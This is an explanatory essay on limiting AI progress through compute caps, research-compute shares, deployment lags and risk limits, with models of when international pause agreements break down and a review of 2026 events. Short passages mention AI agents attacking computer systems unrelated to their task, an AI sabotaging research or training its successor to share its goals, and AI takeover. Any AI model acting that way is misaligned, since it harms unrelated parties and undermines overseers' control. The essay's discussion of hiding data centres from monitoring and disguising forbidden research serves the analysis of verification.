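Algorithms keep improving under a cap on training compute, so a fixed cap gradually allows more capable models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly this happens. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. To isolate the effect of compute on the score, it compares models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, where the training method stayed the same. It attributes the remaining improvement in frontier models to better algorithms and data. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

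The estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave different results, and the full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. Scher and colleagues use an older figure of threefold a year.

Suppose a government limits training runs to 10^26 operations because it believes a model trained with more would be dangerous. The table gives the compute a developer would need to reach the same capability in later years, and the number of H100s that could complete the run in about four months.

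| Years after the limit | Compute at sixfold a year | H100s needed | Compute at threefold a year | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 370 |

At the sixfold rate, the limit becomes ten times weaker in about 15 months if left unchanged. To hold capability steady, the government would have to lower it by about 14 per cent every month. At the threefold rate, the limit takes about 25 months to become ten times weaker.

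The loss of force also makes hidden sites more important. In the example, a secret project at first needs a data centre about as large as the smallest that satellites reliably find. Within a year, it can use one that they would probably miss. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones.

Ho and colleagues' results suggest that a cap on training compute alone would still allow a lot of progress. On the scale they use, frontier models have been gaining about 0.55 points a year, and better algorithms would add about 0.3 points a year even if training compute stayed the same. On those figures, freezing the size of training runs would remove a little less than half of the yearly gain. Progress could be slower than this under a real limit, because many past algorithmic improvements helped most in very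 large runs, which the limit would forbid.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said some of these models had advanced the frontier. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, and said that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June.

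Lowering a threshold affects more companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and help richer laboratories. Sacks put leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times higher, but Anthropic's figures suggest that his estimate overstates the compute some frontier models need.

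backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may well have used more than 10^26. The reply guessed that one of them, Claude Fable 5, had used 3 × 10^26, and that with the better methods of late 2026 a developer could match it with about 10^26. If that is right, such a run still needs a fairly large data centre, though another year of similar progress would change this.

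The damage also depends on where governments set the limit. Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would not have broken a limit of 10^27, but the MIRI limit is 10^24, a hundred times lower than 10^26. It is that low partly to allow for better algorithms.

Several proposals let regulators adjust the limit over time. *Keep the Future Human* would allow an international agency to lower it as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest running a broad set of capability tests and lowering the limit whenever a model matches an earlier result with less compute. This would work for models that regulators can test, but the more efficient method would already exist by the time the tests detected it, and a lower limit is harder to enforce against small hidden sites.

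A limit could also apply to a model's performance. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses an OpenAI proposal for limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A better algorithm lowers the loss with the same compute, so such a limit would catch some improvements that a compute threshold misses. But it would not count what the model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to write code and solve scientific problems.

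Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms. Otherwise, they argue, even consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and nobody knows how to monitor those. Their plan therefore adds interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and protection for whistleblowers. A government that controlled only chips could still hold back most of the overhang, but at the rates in the table, small projects might be able to get around the limit within a few years.

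### Work that a training cap leaves alone

Developers can make an AI system more useful without a large training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that specialised further training, such as teaching a model to use tools, takes far less compute than the initial training. Estimates of training compute often leave it out. The MIRI draft addresses this gap by limiting further training to 10^23 operations, but the limit does not cover methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. A company could therefore keep improving the software that turns a model into an agent, for example by giving the agent a better memory or letting several copies divide up a task.

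If this work continued during a pause, people would encounter some new capabilities gradually, and developers would have less to add when the cap ended. But capabilities would keep improving under the cap, and agents might become good enough at AI research to find better algorithms that weaken it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research. In August 2025, they thought models were not yet obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Amodei's account of AI helping to build the next generation of models suggests that it matters now. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users might disguise forbidden work as permitted work. It adds that running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored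 almost every relevant cluster.

Some recent proposals would limit how much compute a company uses for capability research, whatever the size of its training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing by purpose. In their example, a company cuts the share of compute it uses for capability research from 66 to 20 per cent and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. They concede that the basic version would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. That error would be small compared with the cut in their example. As a voluntary first step, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and describes a plan to admit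 outside evaluators.

Even with an accurate log, regulators would still have to decide which research counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully may make it safer, but it also makes it a better product and research assistant. Christiano's alignment research on human feedback, for example, helped produce ChatGPT. If regulators classify such work as safety research, companies can use it to keep raising capability, but if they classify it as capability research, they may stop some of the work that a pause is supposed to make time for.

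## Releasing unused compute in stages

As AI Impacts pointed out, a restriction on compute leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, and progress can then catch up. Registers and inspections are meant to prevent evasion. Governments could avoid a sudden end by letting developers move the accumulated compute into frontier work gradually.

### How long it takes to clear an overhang

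Suppose a cap keeps training runs at the same size for two years while the leading developer's available compute grows fourfold a year. At the end, the developer could do a run 16 times as large as the cap allows. A government can avoid a sixteenfold jump by raising the cap gradually. But the developer will keep getting new chips during that time, so the cap has to rise faster than available compute to close the gap.

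If available compute grows by a factor of *g* a year and the pause lasts *n* years, clearing the overhang over the next *d* years requires the cap to grow by a factor of

*g*^(1 + *n*/*d*)

a year. In the example, clearing it in two years means sixteenfold growth a year, and clearing it in four means eightfold growth. The table follows the four-year version, counting the largest run allowed during the pause as 1.

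| Years after the pause | Largest permitted run | Largest possible run | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 16-fold |
| 1 | 8 | 64 | 8-fold |
| 2 | 64 | 256 | 4-fold |
| 3 | 512 | 1,024 | 2-fold |
| 4 | 4,096 | 4,096 | None |

Even eightfold growth is faster than the fivefold growth of recent years. A government that capped the growth of training runs at fivefold a year would need over 12 years to clear the overhang. With a cap of fourfold a year, the overhang would stay sixteenfold, and with a lower cap it would widen. In either case, the government would have to enforce the cap indefinitely.

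The overhang would clear sooner if the supply of chips grew more slowly. If available compute only doubled each year after the pause, a cap that rose fourfold a year would clear the overhang in four years. Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, thinks weaker demand for chips could slow the growth in supply if an AI slowdown lasted several years.

Calero also gives a reason not to let an overhang grow indefinitely. Each year, exceeding the limit gets cheaper and gives whoever does it a larger jump in capability.

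Governments could control the release with four kinds of rule, which differ in what they hold fixed.

| Rule | What it fixes | What can vary | What happens to the overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap that rises on a schedule | The largest permitted run on each date | Capability and danger | Shrinks only if the cap rises faster than available compute |
| Limit on the share of compute used for capability research | How a company divides its compute | The amount of research compute, and the danger | Stays the same in proportion to the company's compute |
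| Limit on which models may do AI research | The age or capability of the models that help researchers | The speed of progress, and the danger | Consists mainly of newer models that researchers cannot use yet |
| Steps conditional on assessed risk | The danger a company may create | The date of each advance | Grows while a company waits for approval |

### A training cap that rises on a schedule

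The best-known schedule is from Cleo Nardo's 2023 LessWrong post *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. It would let the largest training run grow by up to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, a factor of 10^0.2 or about 1.6, which means doubling every 18 months. Training runs had been growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Nardo modelled the target on the 2°C limit in climate policy, a single number that people could support for different reasons and pursue through different policies.

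The cap starts at 10^24 operations in 2022 and rises to 10^25 in 2027, 10^26 in 2032 and 10^27 in 2037. Nardo chose a start date in the past so that nobody could get a looser limit by delaying the negotiations. Nardo estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.8 × 10^25 operations, so OpenAI could not have released it until March 2029. The cap would therefore have worked as a pause of about six years, followed by slow growth.

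One commenter wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the rough doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The commenter feared that under a slower limit a large overhang would persist and somebody could easily rush ahead. Nardo's limit does rise faster than Moore's law, but available compute also grows because companies buy more chips. If available compute grows fourfold a year, the gap between it and Nardo's limit widens about 2.5-fold a year and reaches a hundredfold after five years. Even if spending stopped growing and compute per dollar kept improving at its recent 49 per cent a year, the limit would take about 45 years to close a sixteenfold overhang.

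Another commenter was willing to accept the overhang because stopping people from exploiting it seemed "potentially easier than solving alignment on a very short timescale". This applies the third premise of the argument against acceleration to a permanent overhang.

Better algorithms complicate the schedule further. Nardo suggested measuring an "effective training footprint", which counts an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a result as a doubling of the run's size. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a cap that lets the footprint grow 1.6-fold a year requires the number of operations to fall by almost half each year. Unused chips would then accumulate even faster, even though the cap on the footprint is rising.

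Under a schedule, companies know years ahead what they may do, but the compute limit keeps rising whether or not anyone has learned to make the next models safe. One reader preferred a moratorium that would last until people understood AI better and pointed out that climate agreements do not allow a fixed amount of warming every decade.

Calero's case for a slowly rising cap depends on adding time in what Calero calls the *critical window*, the range of capability just below the dangerous level, where preparation achieves most. A cap that rises slowly all the way through this window adds time there, whereas an early six-month pause does not.

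How much time a staged release adds depends on research compute as well as on the largest runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the model, halving the growth of compute, including compute for experiments, also halves the growth of the time horizon. But the model assumes that AI can't rapidly improve its own software without more chips. Calero estimates that final training runs use only about a tenth of a developer's research compute, so a cap on those runs alone would leave most research compute unrestricted.

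### The AI Futures Project's four options

The other three kinds of rule all appear in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group wrote this plan in about a week in August 2026, after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, and called its proposals tentative. It recommends starting with the simplest option and moving to harder ones, using either the second or the third but not both:

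1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, such as 70 and 25 per cent.
3. A rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research.
4. A limit on the existential risk each company may create, such as 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

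The 1 per cent figure comes from the worked example that Gan later used, in which limits on risk cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group acknowledged that even 1 per cent a month is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and such a failure would kill far fewer people than an AI catastrophe.

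The plan also assumes that the United States can delay for about a year without losing its lead. The group put that lead at four to eight months, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important advantage is in compute, where the United States leads by about nine to one. If so, the United States could delay longer and keep its lead, provided its chips remain available when it needs them.

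### Limiting the share of compute used for research

With 70 per cent of compute going to customers and 25 per cent to safety research, a company has 5 per cent left for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumed that the safety research would add as much to capability as spending another 5 per cent of compute on capability research. It would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, rather than ask regulators to decide which research counts as safety. A company that labelled capability research as safety would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

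In November 2026 the group turned to a simpler version. Dean and Larsen would combine their audited compute logs with a 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027. Any work that improves capability would count towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to set up a more lasting regime.

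A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Suppose a company cuts capability research from 66 per cent of its compute, the figure in Dean and Larsen's example, to 15 per cent. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, it needs almost 13 months to regain its earlier research compute. Gan's equation implies that a cut at the start of an 18-month takeoff would delay the end by about 9 months, and an earlier cut by closer to 13.

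These figures depend on research slowing down when it has less compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, supports this assumption. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80 per cent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute as well. In the equation Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

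(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour stayed the same, a cut from 66 to 15 per cent would roughly halve the speed of progress. Progress would slow further if the company also had fewer chips for running AI researchers.

A limit on shares has an advantage over a fixed training cap because the overhang does not keep growing relative to permitted use. However long the limit lasts, a company that abandons it can raise its research compute by a factor of 4.4, from 15 per cent of its total compute to 66 per cent. The government can also release this compute in small steps. If it raised the limit by five percentage points every three months, the company would return to 66 per cent after about two and a half years. Over that period, its research compute would grow about sevenfold a year on average, instead of fourfold.

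The company could still use its whole research allowance on one training run, so Calero would add a cap on individual runs as a backstop, and a tax that rises as a company approaches its research limit. The tax relieves some of the pressure because companies will pay more as research becomes more valuable, but for the same reason it gradually stops slowing them down. Calero also warns that limiting each company's total research compute restrains only the leaders and lets smaller rivals catch up.

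### Limiting which models may do AI research

A company can also keep its chips working but wait before using its newest model to build the next one. This delay has little effect until models start improving quickly, and then it has a large one. In Gan's scenario, research with the same compute is ten times as fast with the best model at the end of takeoff as with the best model at the start. If researchers must use a model that trails the newest by half that range, they work about a third as fast as they could. When the delay ends, research immediately becomes about three times as fast, even if the company has no idle chips.

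The AI Futures Project likes this option partly because it has the most effect when takeoff is fast and therefore most dangerous. It also delays the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them internally for research, which would give society more warning of what the models can do.

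In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal "speed limit" meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

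Lifland welcomed the idea but thought the period was too short. The table gives the median delays from his group's model, which assumes that the waiting periods start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement, however small.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
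| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so the company makes up nearly all the lost time. If the model is roughly right, holding back training runs without slowing the research behind them achieves very little.

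The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much harsher. He calculates that if there are six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, waiting 14 days for each adds only 84 days. He considers even this generous, since there may be fewer generations and an overhang may build up during each wait. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal legislation should set a minimum which states can exceed, but criticises the strategy behind the essay. He argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead so that others will copy its safety practices also encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

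A longer lag would address some of these objections. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think a cap on research compute is about as good as a lag, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more effect later.

### Making each step depend on risk

None of these rules depends directly on whether the next model is safe enough to build. Under the AI Futures Project's fourth option, assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's plans, and a company could advance as long as the estimate stayed below the limit. It could gain time by accepting a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a related rule for automated AI research. Once such research crosses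 a risk threshold, companies would have an incentive to move compute and staff to safety work or to new uses of existing models.

The assessment is the weak point, because companies would press assessors for favourable estimates and a government could use such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. In August the AI Futures Project still thought this regime would be ideal if governments could run it well. By December Lifland preferred caps on research compute to rules that block models until their safety improves.

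Gan shows that if safety research turns out to be less productive than expected, fixed shares of compute still produce the same delay but with greater danger, while a limit on risk keeps the danger down but lengthens the delay. In Gan's scenario, the delay under a risk limit grows from 12 months under the original assumptions to 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that feared a rival could not promise to keep such a limit.

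A risk limit also slows progress mostly towards the end of takeoff, when models are most dangerous, whereas fixed shares add most of their time early. The AI Futures Project considers the later delay an advantage because capable models can help with alignment. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, Gan finds that minimum shares for customers and safety lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the effect of a risk limit ranges from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall. Late delay helps if safety research becomes more productive as models improve or compute grows, or if the danger continues after takeoff. Otherwise, it can extend the time spent with dangerous models without teaching researchers enough to offset the added risk.

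### Using the overhang for safety research

Gan's *learn-then-replay* policy makes use of the overhang, whereas the plans above are all meant to contain it. For a year, a laboratory stops capability research and puts all its compute into safety, while its stock of compute grows fourfold. The laboratory then makes the same progress it would have made without the pause, exactly one year late.

The laboratory would originally have used half its compute for capability research. After the stock has quadrupled, one eighth provides the same amount:

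1/8 × 4 = 1/2

Both sides keep growing at the same rate, so one eighth of the compute remains enough until the end of takeoff, and the other seven eighths can go to safety research. The laboratory never uses the extra compute to catch up, and much more safety research precedes each generation of models.

Gan tests whether this policy can meet two limits at once. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and the combined hazard from all companies may not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the hazard limit, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even with all compute on safety, so they need at least 17.2 months. The whole takeoff can last at most 30 months. If safety research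 is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no rule can meet both limits.

Learn-then-replay needs safety research to be 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, so a month of research at the usual share of compute must remove about 5.8 per cent of later hazard. Whether another rule could work between 57 and 69 per cent is unknown. The policy leaves an 8 per cent probability of catastrophe at 69 per cent productivity and 2 per cent at full productivity, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the original scenario.

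Under this plan, customers receive nothing for 30 months. Over five years they lose only 13 per cent of the value of the services they would have had, because most of that value comes later, when compute is plentiful and models are better. If the government can rule out anything below full productivity, customers can lose less. The laboratory studies safety for 7.5 months, then gives about 21 per cent of its compute to capability research, 40 per cent to safety and 39 per cent to customers. Customers then lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value and about half of the value over the first two years, and the probability of catastrophe is again 8 per cent.

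For comparison, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers moving compute from customers to safety without slowing capability research. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Customers still lose some services, but there is no delay.

The very low risks under learn-then-replay depend on two generous assumptions. One is that what researchers learn from the first model protects against all later ones. If half of that knowledge no longer applies by the end of takeoff, the policy requires safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. The other is that compute keeps quadrupling every year, although a laboratory with no customers has no sales to pay for the chips. Investors or a government would have to cover the cost, or the laboratory would have to choose the cheaper version and keep some of its income.

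The policy does not remove the overhang either. At any moment during the replay, the laboratory could quadruple its capability research by raising that research's share of compute from one eighth back to one half. Somebody has to prevent this for the full 18 months, while the models become more valuable and the temptation grows.

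## Whether governments would keep the limits in place

A plan to release compute in stages works only if a government still controls the limit when it is time to raise it. Critics of the third premise expect governments to lose control of the limit under pressure, after which developers would rush to use everything they had accumulated.

### Why a limit might collapse

Pressure against a cap grows with the amount of compute it holds back. If a two-year cap leaves a sixteenfold overhang, as in the earlier example, a developer could exceed the cap by 60 per cent using only a tenth of its chips. With every month of compliance, the developer also loses more sales, and its government forgoes more military and scientific capability.

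Officials would find the cap hard to defend even if it worked, because some voters would see that no disaster had happened and conclude that none was ever going to. Investors would object too. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a leaked Anthropic share prospectus that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. People who bought shares expecting that growth would probably lose money if a government froze the company's models at their present level.

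A government might resist pressure from its own companies but still lift the limits because of a foreign rival. Belrose argued in 2023 that a realistic pause would not be international and would not cover hardware, so research would move to countries with looser rules while chips kept improving. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would keep going. He did not see how anybody could persuade them to stop, because AI was so valuable and a ban so hard to enforce.

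How a limit ends also matters. A new government might repeal it, a court might strike it down, or a war might make it seem too dangerous to keep. A government might also discover that a rival has been cheating, and then want to use every chip it had. Staged scaling offers no protection in that case, because nobody is left to enforce the stages. Bostrom's 2026 list of ways pauses go wrong includes a more explosive takeoff caused by accumulated compute, and a pause that comes so early that people think it was pointless and refuse the next one.

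Critics can overstate how readily governments drop a rule. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium led to the end of nuclear power there, and a cap on AI could last for similar reasons. But a government might lift an AI cap if it feared falling behind a military rival, and Germany did not face that risk when it closed its reactors.

### How growing compute weakens an agreement

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines how long two rival countries would both want to keep a pause. The leader is six months ahead of the follower. Both stop capability research and continue safety research, while their compute keeps growing.

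The follower can advance through its own research or by learning from the leader, which Gan calls *diffusion*. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide, because there is a lot to copy, and it fades as the gap closes. If the follower's own research moves at a constant speed, it catches up with a halted leader after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

months. Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. With *δ* at 0.132 and *u* at 3.9, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. It covers the first part quickly by copying and has to do the rest slowly by itself.

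In Gan's full model, the follower also starts with a catch-up time of 12 months, but its research speeds up as its compute grows. If it secretly breaks the agreement after one year, it catches up in 8.6 months. If it does so after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The shorter catch-up time isn't visible, because both countries' AI models are still exactly as capable as on the first day.

The catch-up time sets the leader's *response window*, the time it has to discover the breach and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it. If restarting takes no time, the window is as long as the catch-up time. The shorter the window, the sooner inspectors have to find a breach.

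How much inspection is enough depends on what each country stands to gain. Gan gives each outcome a value:

- 2.5 if both countries pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 for a country that secretly advances and gets away with it
- 0.6 for a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and the two race, so the cheat gets 1.0. If the probability of being caught in time is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is the worse choice once *q* exceeds about 32 per cent.

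If inspectors make *m* findings a month on average, the chance of a finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32 per cent, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Each country pays 27*m* for the inspections and will pay no more than 1.5, which is what it gains from pausing together instead of racing. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months long.

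| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Until month 18.9, when the window shrinks to 6.89 months, both countries can do better by keeping the agreement than by racing. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

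This is a low standard of security, because a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 per cent chance of success. If governments wanted to cut that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, monitoring would cost each of them about 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth to them. In the model, the countries also might not reach an agreement in the first 18.9 months, because racing remains stable throughout that period. Neither country gains by stopping alone.

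Each side complies with the agreement because the other would otherwise restart development with all the compute it had accumulated. If that threat fails to deter a violation, the agreement ends in the fast catch-up race that people who worry about an overhang want to avoid.

### What the dates depend on

Gan chose most of the inputs to illustrate the model, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the outcome at 4, and expects half the control in a race. The probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Compute doubles every six months, and the planned pause lasts 36 months. Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. The six-month lag and the first catch-up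 time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different dates:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower's time to respond also shrinks as compute grows | 12.4 |
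| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. Gan estimates that it would cut the remaining risk by about a third. That would lower the assumed 10 per cent risk to 6.8 per cent and raise the value of pausing together from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat, and both will pay more for inspections, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

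If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8. By then, less time remains in the planned pause than the follower needs to catch up, so the leader will restart on schedule before a cheating follower can overtake it, and the model no longer applies.

For the limits to hold, a government has to fear a race enough to pay for inspections, but not so much that it would never join one. The 40 per cent risk in the example is much lower than in Gan's takeoff scenario, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent probability of catastrophe. At 80 per cent, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it from breaching the limits. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation lasts only until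 month 10.4. But if a full-speed takeoff carries a risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, the countries gain so little from cooperating that they stop almost at once.

The model may be too pessimistic in treating the follower as having won once it passes the leader's frozen AI models. In Gan's scenario, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still finish the takeoff first, at month 39.6, because it does research much faster. Temporarily losing the lead is decisive only if the follower can use its better AI models immediately, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

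The model also leaves out a risk that could make agreements harder. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's weaknesses. Inspectors in a data centre might learn things that help their own country attack it.

A pause with fixed terms does get weaker, as the critics say. In Gan's model, this happens because the stock of compute grows, which governments can limit. If chip production stopped, the catch-up time would stop shrinking. Production limits are not essential for a short pause, but they matter much more for one that has to last several years.

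### What happened in 2026

In January, Amodei saw no way to persuade authoritarian states to stop. By the end of the year, American companies had made voluntary commitments, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI.

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter came first. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and said the world lacked the tools to set the pace deliberately. It asked for government help in developing those tools but did not commit any signatory or company to slowing down.

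On 12 September, Amodei published a plan with three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
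3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and during the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

Amodei's plan also asked the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, to act against smugglers, and to limit China's remote use of data centres in other countries (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".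 The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". President Trump was no more willing to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

The two governments nevertheless reached a small agreement less than two weeks later, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying they would exchange views on risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An incident channel could help a country respond to a suspected breach of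 limits on AI, but the two governments have not agreed on any limits.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes it as a one-page document that calls for four layers of checks at each company, including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely, and Amodei told reporters it was just "a start". Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

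Anthropic went further in November with its 14-day waiting period and six-week training delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No law required Anthropic to accept this disadvantage, but the company chose the length of the delay itself and could end it at any time.

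States have passed most of the binding AI rules in the United States. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as the news site The Paypers explained in November, but neither sets a maximum rate of progress.

| Measure | Kind | What it requires |
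|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Statement | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Agreement between governments | Talks and communication about incidents |
| White House Accord, September | Voluntary commitment | Internal controls and outside audits |
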